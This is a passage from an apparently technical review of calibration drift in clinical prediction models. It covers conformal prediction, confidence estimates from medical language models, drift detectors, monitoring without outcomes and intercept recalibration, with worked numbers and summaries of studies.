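Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate used for the current case, and errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ set at 0.01, every miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and every success raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine successes cancel out, so the long-run error rate approaches 10% however the data change, and the proof does not assume exchangeability.

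This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a hospital because it covers only the average over a long series. A method could meet it with nine sets that contain both possible answers and a tenth that is wrong. The rule also needs the true outcome soon after each prediction, so it cannot be used for tasks such as breast screening. *OmniST* tested the rule on forecasts for sensor networks, not on patients. The rule maintained coverage most reliably when combined with a cut-off based on recent errors, but this made the intervals wider.

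### When most cases go to a clinician

Most of these repairs work by making prediction sets larger, but a set for a yes-or-no question can hold at most two answers. A set with both answers always contains the truth but gives a clinician no information. If half of the patients have a disease, a model can reach 90% coverage by returning both answers for 80% of patients and guessing at random for the rest.

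In the 82-hospital study, the share of patients who got both answers rose quickly as patients were divided into more groups. With one shared cut-off, the boosted trees never returned both answers for an eICU patient, though 4.8% of the sets were empty. Separate cut-offs for deaths and survivors raised coverage among patients who died to about 90%, but 24.6% of patients then got both answers. When You and colleagues also divided patients into three levels of predicted risk, coverage became more even between groups with and without various measurements, but 63.7% of patients got both answers.

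Mehrtens and colleagues had the same problem with skin images. Their prediction sets could include several of the seven conditions, which may help a dermatologist narrow down a diagnosis. When they grouped the conditions into benign and malignant, the distinction that matters most for treatment, most sets contained both.

Frequent deferral can still be the right response to unfamiliar cases. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* tested a system that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies. The system flagged 22% of new biopsies for pathologist review when they came from the same laboratory and scanner as its training data, and 80% of biopsies with atypical tissue. In the atypical group, conformal prediction reduced errors from 25% to 2%. A department staffed for the 22% rate would need almost four times as many pathologist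 reviews as planned per 100 atypical biopsies.

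## Does the confidence of medical language models carry over to new settings?

The models described so far return a number for each patient, but a large language model, such as GPT-5, returns text. A hospital that wants to send the model's uncertain answers to a clinician first has to derive a confidence from that text. This confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, not the probability of a disease. If a model answers "no pneumonia" with 90% confidence, the implied risk of pneumonia is 10%. The model is calibrated if about 90% of its answers with that confidence are correct.

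### Obtaining a confidence from text

A language model calculates a probability for each possible token before it picks one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. A longer answer needs an average over its tokens. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) used the geometric mean, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give a confidence of 0.62.

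A language model may split the probability of one diagnosis among several wordings, as Tang and Chen (2026) point out in *OmniMed-Jev*. Suppose a model gives "heart attack" a probability of 50% and its synonym "myocardial infarction" 30%. Its confidence in the diagnosis should be 80%, but the probability of the chosen answer's tokens is 50%. Tang and Chen trained a model to divide its probability among a fixed list of answers. In three of four kinds of image task, their measure of miscalibration was lower by a factor of 9 to 126 for this model than for one that wrote its answers. The new model also learned from more labels per image, so the answer format may not explain the whole improvement.

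A simpler approach is to ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage or on a scale. Researchers can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers agree. Or they can use questions with known answers to train a separate estimator that predicts from the language model's internal activations whether an answer is correct.

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) compared token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers as measures of confidence in ten open models on 1,810 exam questions. Agreement between repeated answers worked best overall. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was best at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, but was among the worst calibrated.

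### Judging whether an answer is correct

Free-text answers are harder to score than predictions of death or sepsis, because someone has to decide which answers are right. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) gives the example of a question about a medical image whose recorded answer is "heart". "The cardiac silhouette is enlarged" is also correct, but a program that compares the words would reject it.

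GPT-5-mini graded the answers. It agreed with a human annotator, who was not a medical expert, on 96.5% of a sample of free-text answers. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5-mini rejected an answer that the annotator accepted. A strict grader makes a model look overconfident. If 80% of answers are correct and the grader rejects one in twenty of those, measured accuracy is 76%, and a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by four percentage points.

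### Cut-offs tested in a second setting

Few studies develop a confidence measure in one place and test it in another. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, did this with clinic notes from two groups of children in Uganda. They used 50 patients from one group, cohort A, to develop successive versions of written instructions for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on local prescribing. The confidence in a drug combination is its weighted support across the five versions that did best on 20 further patients.

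| Confidence | Cohort A: share of visits | Same drugs as the physician | Cohort B: share of visits | Same drugs as the physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| At least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| At least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| At least 0.95 | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |

High confidence indicated roughly the same accuracy in both cohorts, even though the cohorts differed enough that a boosted-tree model trained on cohort A did much worse in cohort B. For first visits at which the physician prescribed one drug, that model's top three suggestions included the right drug 70% of the time in cohort A and 42% in cohort B. The language model system's rate fell from 90% to 87%.

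However, both cohorts came from specialist referral centres in one country, and Rajesh and colleagues chose the cut-offs using the test data to illustrate the trade-off. The physician's choice may also reflect which drugs were available, so agreement with it doesn't show that a child got the best treatment.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied cut-offs set on one kind of text to quite different kinds. Their system checks summaries written by a language model for missing information. GPT-5-mini scores each sentence of the original document for its importance and for how well the summary covers it. The system flags a sentence for review if it scores high enough on importance and low enough on coverage. Bedi and colleagues set both cut-offs so that, on average, at most 15% of a document's true omissions, as labelled by GPT-5, go unflagged.

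A pair of cut-offs was set on each of five datasets, which included doctor–patient conversations, hospital notes and chest X-ray reports, and then tested on the other four. The share of unflagged omissions was at most 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers. It was 15.5% in the remaining one, where cut-offs from one set of hospital notes were applied to another.

The cut-offs stayed within the limit on new datasets because they had a wide margin on their own, where they left only 2% to 10% of omissions unflagged. Cut-offs set on X-ray reports left 10.4% unflagged in conversations, twice the 5.2% left by cut-offs set on conversations. Cut-offs set on conversations left 0.4% unflagged in X-ray reports, compared with 2.1% for the reports' own cut-offs, which suggests that clinicians would have had to review more sentences than necessary. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the transferred cut-offs were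 inefficient and recommend setting new ones. A hospital that tightened its cut-offs to save clinicians' time would also lose some of the margin that kept these transfers within the limit.

The cut-offs for hallucinations, which are statements the original document does not support, were not carried over from one dataset to another. Within one set of hospital records, cut-offs based on short documents missed at least one hallucination in 17.5% of long ones, above the 15% limit. Length alone can cause this. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing an unflagged hallucination, a 10-sentence summary has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence summary about 18%.

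Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested a larger change by training estimators on questions about everyday photographs and using them on three sets of questions about medical images. The table gives the ECE across five open models that answer questions about images. The last two rows show the trained estimators with the best discrimination.

| | Radiology (SLAKE) | Mixed images (GMAI-MMBench) | Pathology (PATH-VQA) |
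|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the answers | 61% | 47% | 40% |
| ECE: stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.301 | 0.391 | 0.468 |
| ECE: InternalInspector | 0.031 | 0.152 | 0.155 |
| ECE: BICR | 0.203 | 0.113 | 0.149 |

If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Average stated confidence would then be about 91% on the radiology questions and 86% on the pathology questions, so it would have dropped by 5 points while accuracy fell by 21. This fits *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which, according to Khanmohammadi and colleagues, found that general-purpose models stayed overconfident across sizes and prompts.

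The trained estimators were better calibrated, but not well enough to rely on a fixed cut-off. If an estimator is calibrated, at most 20% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more should be wrong. The error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, dataset and estimator in which any answer reached 0.8. A hospital would have needed local labels to identify those 12 combinations.

### Other specialties, documents and languages

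Confidence can also stop separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked five models for their confidence in their answers to 200 US licensing-exam questions and 200 specialist questions. They use AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. They call this calibration, but it measures discrimination.

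| Model | Licensing exam: accuracy | AUROC | Specialist questions: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

Three of the models gave confidence scores that helped tell right answers from wrong ones on the licensing exam, but the scores lost most of that usefulness on the specialist questions. A deferral threshold can't work at an AUROC near 0.5, because the answers it keeps are about as likely to be wrong as those it defers. The licensing-exam figures are rough, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight questions wrong. The specialist questions also had ten options instead of four, so specialty was not the only change.

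In a separate test of Qwen2.5-32B on specialist questions, agreement between five repeated answers was barely better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52), because the model often gave the same wrong answer every time.

Testoni and Calixto found that calibration varied between medical specialties too. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. In speech and language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. Errors in the answer key could contribute to these uniformly low scores and would make any confident model look miscalibrated.

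The type of document may affect whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 extract facts from 1,000 US drug labels and 100 chest X-ray reports. It was mostly underconfident on the labels, with an ECE of 0.018, and overconfident on the reports, with an ECE of 0.147. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from stricter grading of the reports, where an answer had to match a physician's annotation exactly in wording and category. For the labels, GPT-5-mini checked whether the text supported each fact.

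Evidence on languages is more limited. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports accuracy above 83% in English, Hindi and Punjabi among the notes that its system did not defer. The test notes were held-out records from the same dataset, so the result provides little evidence about performance in a language absent during development.

### New models, prompts and guidelines

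Most hospital risk scores stay the same until someone changes them, but a language model may belong to an outside provider, which can replace it while the hospital's cut-offs stay the same. Users can request a dated version for as long as the provider offers it.

Bedi and colleagues replaced the model that wrote the summaries, Llama-3.3-70B, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, and set new cut-offs each time. The error rates stayed within the target, but the share of summary sentences flagged as possible hallucinations rose from about 14% to between 37% and 62%. In a 27-sentence summary, a clinician would have to check 10 to 17 sentences instead of 4. Bedi and colleagues did not test the old cut-offs on the new summaries, so they did not measure the harm from changing models without updating the cut-offs.

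The X-ray results from Shrestha and Kim allow a rough estimate of that harm. For findings that a report describes as present, Llama-4-Maverick met a 10% error target with a cut-off of 0.5, while GPT-4.1 needed 0.998. About 17% of the findings GPT-4.1 extracted in this category were wrong. A hospital that switched from Llama to GPT-4.1 and kept the cut-off of 0.5 would probably accept nearly all of GPT-4.1's findings, and its error rate would rise from about 10% to about 17%.

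Changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, added expressions of uncertainty to the prompts for 500 exam questions and, in a separate test, removed clinical information. Accuracy fell but confidence barely changed, so calibration got worse. These changes were meant to make the questions harder, so routine edits to a hospital's prompt may affect calibration less.

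A separate estimator might at least detect vague questions. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes one that recognised them in an exam dataset it had not been trained on. Detecting vague questions would not catch every error, because a model can also answer a clear question wrongly.

New guidelines cause a form of concept shift because they change the correct answer to the same question. A model trained mostly on text from before 2023 might still recommend the pooled cohort equations for cardiovascular risk instead of PREVENT. Its confidence could be high because the older text supports that recommendation, and repeated answers would agree for the same reason. None of the studies described here measured confidence before and after a guideline changed. The closest evidence concerns a change of place. Neurologists who reviewed a general-purpose model's reasoning on the Ugandan notes found that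 its errors reflected Western prescribing habits.

### Evidence from patient records

None of these studies followed patients after a language model's confidence had determined whether a clinician reviewed their case. Exam results can't fill this gap, because an exam question usually supplies the relevant facts and has one accepted answer, whereas a patient's record may be incomplete or contradictory.

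*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) used the real treatment histories of 136 US patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini decided whether each change of drugs began a new line of therapy, a stage of treatment that researchers use to select patients for studies. In simulations, clinicians reviewed the patients whose classifications were least certain first, until no more than 5% of all patients still had an uncorrected error.

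Clinicians had to review 62% of patients when GPT-5-mini's stated confidence set the order, compared with 82% in random order. Stated confidence therefore helped, but a confidence score based on how often clinicians had overturned similar decisions reduced the share further, to 45%. The definition of a new line differs between studies, so clinicians would probably have to build up a new set of these decisions for the next study. Oni and colleagues did not test the method on a second database.

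Bedi and colleagues observed clinicians directly, although the documents came from research datasets. Three clinician co-authors completed 75 reviews, about half of them with flags. They noticed 50% of the omissions without flags, while they or the system identified 79% with flags. But when GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags.

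## How can a hospital detect calibration drift?

To check whether a model is still calibrated, a hospital has to compare the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. This is difficult because outcomes often arrive late and serious events are rare. When clinicians act on a useful model's predictions, they also prevent some of the predicted events, so accurate predictions can look too high.

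How long a hospital must wait to check a model's predictions depends on the outcome. After a month, a hospital knows who died within 30 days of surgery. Tanner and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. A clinic must wait five years to fully check this year's predictions from such a model.

Drift takes longer to detect when the predicted event is rare. Suppose a model's O:E falls from 1 to 0.8. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital needs enough patients for about 184 predicted events. That means 920 patients if the average predicted risk is 20%, but 9,200 if it is 2%. At 500 patients a month, collecting data on 9,200 would take about a year and a half.

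### When successful alerts make a model look wrong

Suppose a model correctly predicts risk under usual care, and the hospital adds an alert for patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more. Staff treat every flagged patient, which halves their risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Predicted events | Events without alerts | Events with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
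| All | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 80 |

With alerts, the O:E falls from 1 to 0.67 and the calibration slope from 1 to 0.61. Even the AUROC falls, from 0.77 to 0.66, because half of the events among the highest-scoring patients no longer happen. The model appears to have deteriorated on all three measures, although its alerts prevented 40 events.

If the hospital recalibrates the model to these outcomes, the flagged patients' predicted risk drops from 40% to 20%. That is below the alert threshold, so staff stop treating them early, and the number of events rises back to 40.

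One model can also distort another model's data. ACP Internist describes an intensive-care simulation, using data from 130,000 admissions, in which a mortality model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a kidney-injury model had been in use. In another scenario, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to I.M. Matters (2023), a magazine for internal medicine physicians.

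### Estimating the risk without an alert

One solution is to include treatment in the model, so that it predicts one risk with treatment and another without. For the flagged patients above, these risks would be 20% and 40%, and the hospital would compare treated patients' outcomes with the 20% prediction. This requires a good estimate of the treatment's effect and a record of what staff did because of the alert. The researchers who ran the simulation recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information. But the record may not show that a nurse checked a flagged patient more often.

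A hospital could also withhold a random share of alerts and observe those patients under usual care. If it withheld a tenth of the alerts in the example, about 8 of the 20 patients would have the event instead of 4. The hospital would still learn little about the true risk, because the 95% interval around 8 out of 20 runs from about 22% to 61%. To measure a 40% risk to within five percentage points, it would have to withhold about 370 alerts, which would lead to about 74 additional events.

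Withholding the alert is hard to justify once staff know that it helps patients. It is easier to justify before then, for example while the hospital runs the model silently for some months or introduces it on wards in random order. However, once every ward has the alert, the hospital can no longer compare patients with and without it, so this method can't detect drift in later years.

Causal methods try to estimate the untreated risk from ordinary records. Suppose half of the 200 flagged patients are severely ill, with an untreated risk of 60%, and half are mildly ill, with an untreated risk of 20%. Staff treat 80 of the severe cases and 40 of the mild ones. The event then occurs in 24 of the 80 untreated patients (30%), 12 from each group, so the model's prediction of 40% looks too high.

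The comparison is unfair because most of the untreated patients were mildly ill. To correct this, the hospital gives each untreated patient a weight of

1 / (probability that a patient like this goes untreated)

Each of the 20 severe cases then counts as five patients and each of the 60 mild cases as 1.67, so the two groups are equally large again. The weighted event rate is 40%, as predicted. This weighting avoids withholding alerts, but it works only if the records show who was severely ill. It also requires some untreated patients in every group, and the more often staff act on the alert, the fewer of these there are.

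### A detector that learns from every patient

In 2020, Davis and colleagues published a detector that can check calibration after each patient instead of once a year. It continually updates a calibration curve and tracks recent errors over a window whose length adapts to the data. It needs only predictions and outcomes, so it can monitor many types of model.

The formula for the calibration slope gives a simple version of the curve: logit(c) = a + b × logit(p), where c is the estimated true risk for a prediction p. Starting from a calibrated model, with a at 0 and b at 1, the detector works as follows:

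1. When a patient's outcome y arrives (1 for an event, 0 for none), the detector moves the curve slightly towards it. It adds η × (y − c) to a and η × (y − c) × logit(p) to b, where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.
2. It records the current calibration error for that patient, which is the distance between p and c.
3. It adds the error to a window of past errors and splits the window into an older and a newer part, trying many different split points.
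4. If the newer errors are larger on average by more than a set limit, it raises an alarm and drops the older part. Otherwise, it keeps the whole window, which grows with the next patient.

If η is 0.01 and a patient has a predicted risk of 20%, the curve's estimate for a 20% prediction rises to about 20.4% if the patient has the event and falls to 19.9% if not. An event moves the curve about four times as far as a non-event, so the movements balance when one patient in five has an event. If only one in ten does, the curve keeps sinking and the recorded errors grow. A larger η makes the curve respond faster to both drift and chance variation.

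The adaptive window comes from a method called ADWIN. For n₀ older and n₁ newer errors, n in total, its simplest limit is

limit = √[ ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ]

where δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. With 5,000 older errors, 1,000 newer ones and δ at 5%, the average error has to rise by 8.9 percentage points. That is a large change, because this limit allows for errors anywhere between 0 and 1. A version of the limit that uses the errors' actual spread is more sensitive. If their standard deviation is three points, it triggers an alarm at a rise of about 1.5 points.

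Davis and colleagues report that the detector found calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the window that remained after an alarm consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began. This makes the window more useful for updating the model, because older patients would bias the updated model towards the old risk. Davis's doctoral thesis, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (2019), presents the detector as part of a larger system that also includes a test for choosing an updating method.

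A hospital also needs to know how quickly the detector responds and how often it raises false alarms. The documentation for CapyMOA, a program for analysing data streams, defines delay as the number of cases between the start of the drift and the alarm. In its non-clinical example, the ADWIN detector had a delay of 24 cases. If a hospital sees ten patients a day and waits 30 days for each outcome, a detector with that delay would raise the alarm only after about 324 patients had received predictions affected by the drift.

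The limit's actual false-alarm rate may differ from its theoretical rate, because the formula treats the errors as independent but the detector calculates successive errors from almost the same curve. A hospital can measure the actual rate by simulating outcomes for its own past predictions, using each predicted risk as the probability of an event. The model is then calibrated by construction, so every alarm is false. To measure how quickly the detector responds to drift, the hospital halves the odds of an event from a chosen patient onwards and counts how many more patients the detector needs before it raises an alarm.

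### Monitoring without outcomes

Because outcomes are slow to arrive, researchers have also looked for drift in data available sooner. Guan and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a model's inputs and monitoring its outputs, such as its average confidence or how often it predicts each answer. The recall rate in the London breast-screening test was one such output.

A study of 109,802 stays at seven large hospitals in the Toronto area examined this approach with a model that predicts death within two weeks for general internal medicine patients. The model updated its prediction every 24 hours from laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data.

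To compare two groups of patients, the researchers ran both groups' records through the model and tested whether the results could have come from the same distribution. This comparison doesn't use data on which patients died. One way to run such a test is to measure the difference between the groups' results, shuffle patients between the groups many times, and count how often a difference at least as large appears by chance.

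The researchers called a shift harmful if the test gave a p-value below 0.05. They found such shifts, along with worse performance, in five cases:

- from community hospitals to academic hospitals
- from daytime to night-time admissions
- from patients who did not come from nursing homes to patients who did
- from patients transferred from acute-care institutions to other patients
- from those other patients to the transferred ones

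The first three shifts occurred in only one direction. For example, a model trained at academic hospitals transferred well to community hospitals, perhaps because academic hospitals also treat most kinds of patients found elsewhere. The test detected no harmful shift between seasons or sexes.

The Toronto group then simulated live use. They trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018 and compared new patients with the old ones in a 14-day rolling window from March 2019 to August 2020. When the test found a shift, they trained the model further on recent patients. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged, including during the early pandemic. Updates still worked when the outcomes they used were up to 60 days old. Performance got worse when updates used more than about 180 days of past data or too many rounds of training.

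A p-value limit of 0.01 and 1,000 patients per test worked best, but the researchers warn that another task may need different settings. Across hospitals, it was usually best to train a model on data from hospitals of the same type and then adjust it to local patients. This improved performance at every hospital except one. Training on data from all seven hospitals together was never the best option.

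The study judged performance by the AUROC and a related metric, neither of which measures calibration. Its results therefore support using outcome-free monitoring to trigger updates to a model that ranks patients poorly, but they don't show that such monitoring detects calibration drift.

### Why an input alarm isn't a calibration test

An input alarm can go off while a model is still calibrated, and a model can lose its calibration without triggering one. The example with predicted risks of 5% and 40% shows both, if we now assume that alerts don't prompt treatment.

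| | Patients at 5% | Patients at 40% | Predicted events | Observed events | O:E | Input alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original period | 800 | 200 | 120 | 120 | 1.00 | – |
| More high-risk patients | 600 | 400 | 190 | 190 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Better care for everyone | 800 | 200 | 120 | 60 | 0.50 | No |

In the second row, the hospital admits sicker patients, but the model still predicts their risk correctly. In the third row, the patients look the same as before, but half as many have the event. No test of inputs or outputs can detect that change, however many patients it includes. The Toronto data contained a milder case of a harmless alarm, in which the test detected a shift among patients aged 45 to 64 but the AUROC did not fall.

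Input alarms are more useful for finding faults in the data. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, a commentary, cites nine real-world examples in which a change in how clinicians measured predictors caused miscalibration. Input alarms can also catch the missing and late data that often preceded calibration loss in *Validation is not enough*. If a laboratory starts to report a value in different units, an input alarm can flag the problem the same day.

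A hospital can also run a fixed set of old cases through the model at regular intervals. This detects changes in the model itself, which matters if an outside provider controls it. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time when researchers repeated radiology exam questions after several months. Some of these changes may be random, so the hospital would first need to run the same cases twice on one day to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

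### False alarms from repeated tests

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital repeats it every month on new patients, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it monitors 20 combinations of measure and patient group, it runs 240 tests a year and should expect about 12 false alarms. After investigating that many false alarms, staff may ignore a real one.

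The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests with a total rate of 5%, each test gets a limit of 0.25%. According to the documentation for Alibi Detect, a drift-detection program, this can be too strict when the tested features are related. If all 20 features always change together, the total false-alarm rate is only 0.25%, so the tests miss shifts they should find.

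Testing each feature separately can also miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 70 and half take a blood thinner. If the older patients took the drug last year and the younger ones take it this year, both shares are still 50%. Tests that compare all features jointly can find such a change, but they are more complex.

Sequential tests let a hospital check after every patient without inflating the error rate. One version compares two explanations of the outcomes. Under the first, each prediction p is correct. Under the second, the true odds are half the predicted odds, which gives a lower risk q. The test starts at 1 and is multiplied after each patient by

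- q/p if the patient has the event
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if not

For a predicted risk of 20%, q is 11.1%, so an event multiplies the total by 0.56 and a patient without an event multiplies it by 1.11. If the model is calibrated, the average multiplier is 1 (0.2 × 0.56 + 0.8 × 1.11), and the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The chance that a gambler turns 1 dollar into 20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. A hospital that raises an alarm when the total reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

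If the odds have halved, the total reaches 20 after about 106 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, or about 980 patients with a predicted risk of 2%. These figures assume that drift was present from the start. If the model is calibrated for its first 1,000 patients at 20% risk, the total shrinks towards zero, and it then takes nearly 1,300 patients after drift begins to reach 20.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by never letting the total fall below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so the hospital sets the alarm limit to control how often they occur. A limit of 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 patients between false alarms. With that limit, if the odds of the outcome halve at a predicted risk of 20%, the chart triggers an alarm after about 325 patients. Dolin and colleagues cite the use of such charts to track the inputs of medical AI.

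Dolin and colleagues point to methods for hospitals with many monitors that limit the expected share of alarms that are false. With one such method, e-BH, a hospital with 20 monitors and a limit of 10% accepts a single alarm only if that monitor's total reaches 200. If two monitors reach 100, it accepts both alarms. The totals come from the gambling test above, not from a CUSUM, and the monitors don't have to be independent.

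### What to decide before monitoring starts

These error rates hold only if the hospital chooses its measure and limit before looking at the results. The monitoring plan has to start with the measure and the largest change the hospital will tolerate. The O:E suits a model that predicts total workload, but a clinic that starts treatment at a 10% risk needs to know whether a predicted 10% is still about right. Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount, not whether it has changed at all. Without such a tolerance, a large health system with 100,000 predicted events would probably get an alarm at an O:E of 0.99.

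The plan should also list the patient groups to check, because errors in different groups can cancel out in the total. Each group needs enough events of its own. For a group that makes up 5% of patients and has an average risk, detecting the same fall in O:E takes 20 times as long as for all patients together. A small hospital may therefore have to check only the few groups that matter most, or combine its data with other hospitals' data.

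A short window of recent patients reflects sudden changes sooner than a long one, which mixes old patients with new, but it contains fewer events. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for patients in hospital with COVID-19 that uses the most recent 2,000 patients, a number chosen after estimating how many the updates required. At a hospital with 500 patients a month, this window would cover four months, which could be too long to keep up with changes in a pandemic.

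The alarm limit depends on how much harm a missed drift does compared with a false alarm. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) proves that a limit that adapts to the data can perform much better than any fixed limit. After each alarm, its algorithm runs three models in parallel to judge whether the alarm was late, correct or false, and then adjusts the limit. A hospital could adopt such a rule in advance, but if its model predicts five-year outcomes, it would wait years for each adjustment.

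The plan also needs a response to each kind of alarm. Automatic updating is risky because it can make calibration worse. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which, when the event rate stayed constant, updated models had worse calibration intercepts and slopes than an unchanged model. Tanner and colleagues compared two updating strategies. One updated the model only after its performance declined or its structure changed, and the other tested possible updates whenever new data arrived. Over ten years, both gave better overall calibration and discrimination than no updating.

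An interview in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* reports that the positive predictive value of a VA risk score fell by 4% between 2016 and 2021, which meant about 18,000 additional false positives among more than five million veterans. It recommends tracking inputs and planning recalibration in advance. If an alarm signals a change in the inputs, staff should check the data feed before changing the model. If an alarm signals fewer events than predicted, they should check whether treatment prompted by the model prevented the missing events. The plan should also name someone with the authority to suspend alerts during these checks.

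## Which recalibration methods work, and how much local data do they need?

Once a hospital has found calibration drift and ruled out a fault in the data feed, it can adjust the model to its own patients. Adjustments range from changing one number to replacing every coefficient. Larger adjustments can repair more kinds of drift, but they need more data and can make predictions worse if the hospital has too few events.

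### Correcting the intercept

The simplest method adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds:

logit(new p) = a + logit(p)

Adding a constant a to the model's intercept multiplies all predicted odds by e^a. This corrects for prevalence shift and for any concept shift that changes everyone's odds by the same factor, as safer anaesthesia might. It can't help when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The usual estimate of a makes the new predictions add up to the number of events that occurred.

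That number varies by chance, so the estimate has a standard error of at least

1 / √(sum of p(1 − p))

For 500 patients with a risk of 20%, the sum is 500 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 80 and the standard error is about 0.11. For 50 such patients, the standard error is about 0.35. When prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the right correction is 0.81, which multiplies the odds by 2.25. The 95% interval for that multiplier is 1.8 to 2.8 with 500 patients and 1.1 to 4.5 with 50.

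Recalibrating on even 50 patients is usually better than not recalibrating when the drift is that large, but it can make the model worse if the drift is small. If the true shift on the log-odds scale is a, an uncorrected model has a squared error of a², while a corrected one has an average squared error equal to the square of the estimated shift's standard error. With 50 patients, that standard error is 0.35, so a correction increases the error on average unless the true shift exceeds 0.35, a change in the odds of about 40%.

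Rare outcomes require far more patients. At a risk of 2%, a standard error of 0.11 requires about 4,100 patients instead of 500. Very small samples may contain no events, which leaves nothing to estimate. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study that recalibrates models on 100 or 500 local patients, counts such a sample as a failure. At an event rate of 3%, about 5% of 100-patient samples contain no events.

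Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, corrected the intercept of a model that predicts medium or giant coronary artery aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. These aneurysms affected 2.4% of patients at the Suzhou hospital where the team developed the model and 9.7% at a second hospital in Fuzhou. In Fuzhou, the correction raised the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E) from 0.21 to 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 1.53.

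Most of the initial error came from the training method rather than the transfer between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues had raised the share of aneurysms in the training data to 49%, so the raw model greatly overestimated risk in Suzhou too. A model calibrated for Suzhou would probably have underestimated risk in Fuzhou, where aneurysms were four times as common. They also estimated and tested the correction on the same 443 Fuzhou patients, which forces the O:E ratio to 1. The calibration slope stayed at about 0.7, as it must when only the intercept changes, and predictions above 20% were still too high.

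### Correcting without local outcomes

The intercept estimate uses only the total number of events, so a hospital that knows its event rate from another source may not need individual outcomes. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a model that predicts antibiotic resistance before culture results arrive. Outside hospitals can enter their own resistance rate, for example from an antibiogram, a hospital's summary of how often its bacteria resist each drug. The program then calculates

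logit(local p) = logit(p) − logit(training prevalence) + logit(local prevalence)

If 20% of infections were resistant in the training data and 35% are resistant locally, a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 19%. This is another form of the odds correction for prevalence shift. It requires resistant infections to look the same at both hospitals, and susceptible ones too. The researchers tested it on data they had resampled to different prevalences without changing the scores within each class, which guaranteed that this requirement was met.

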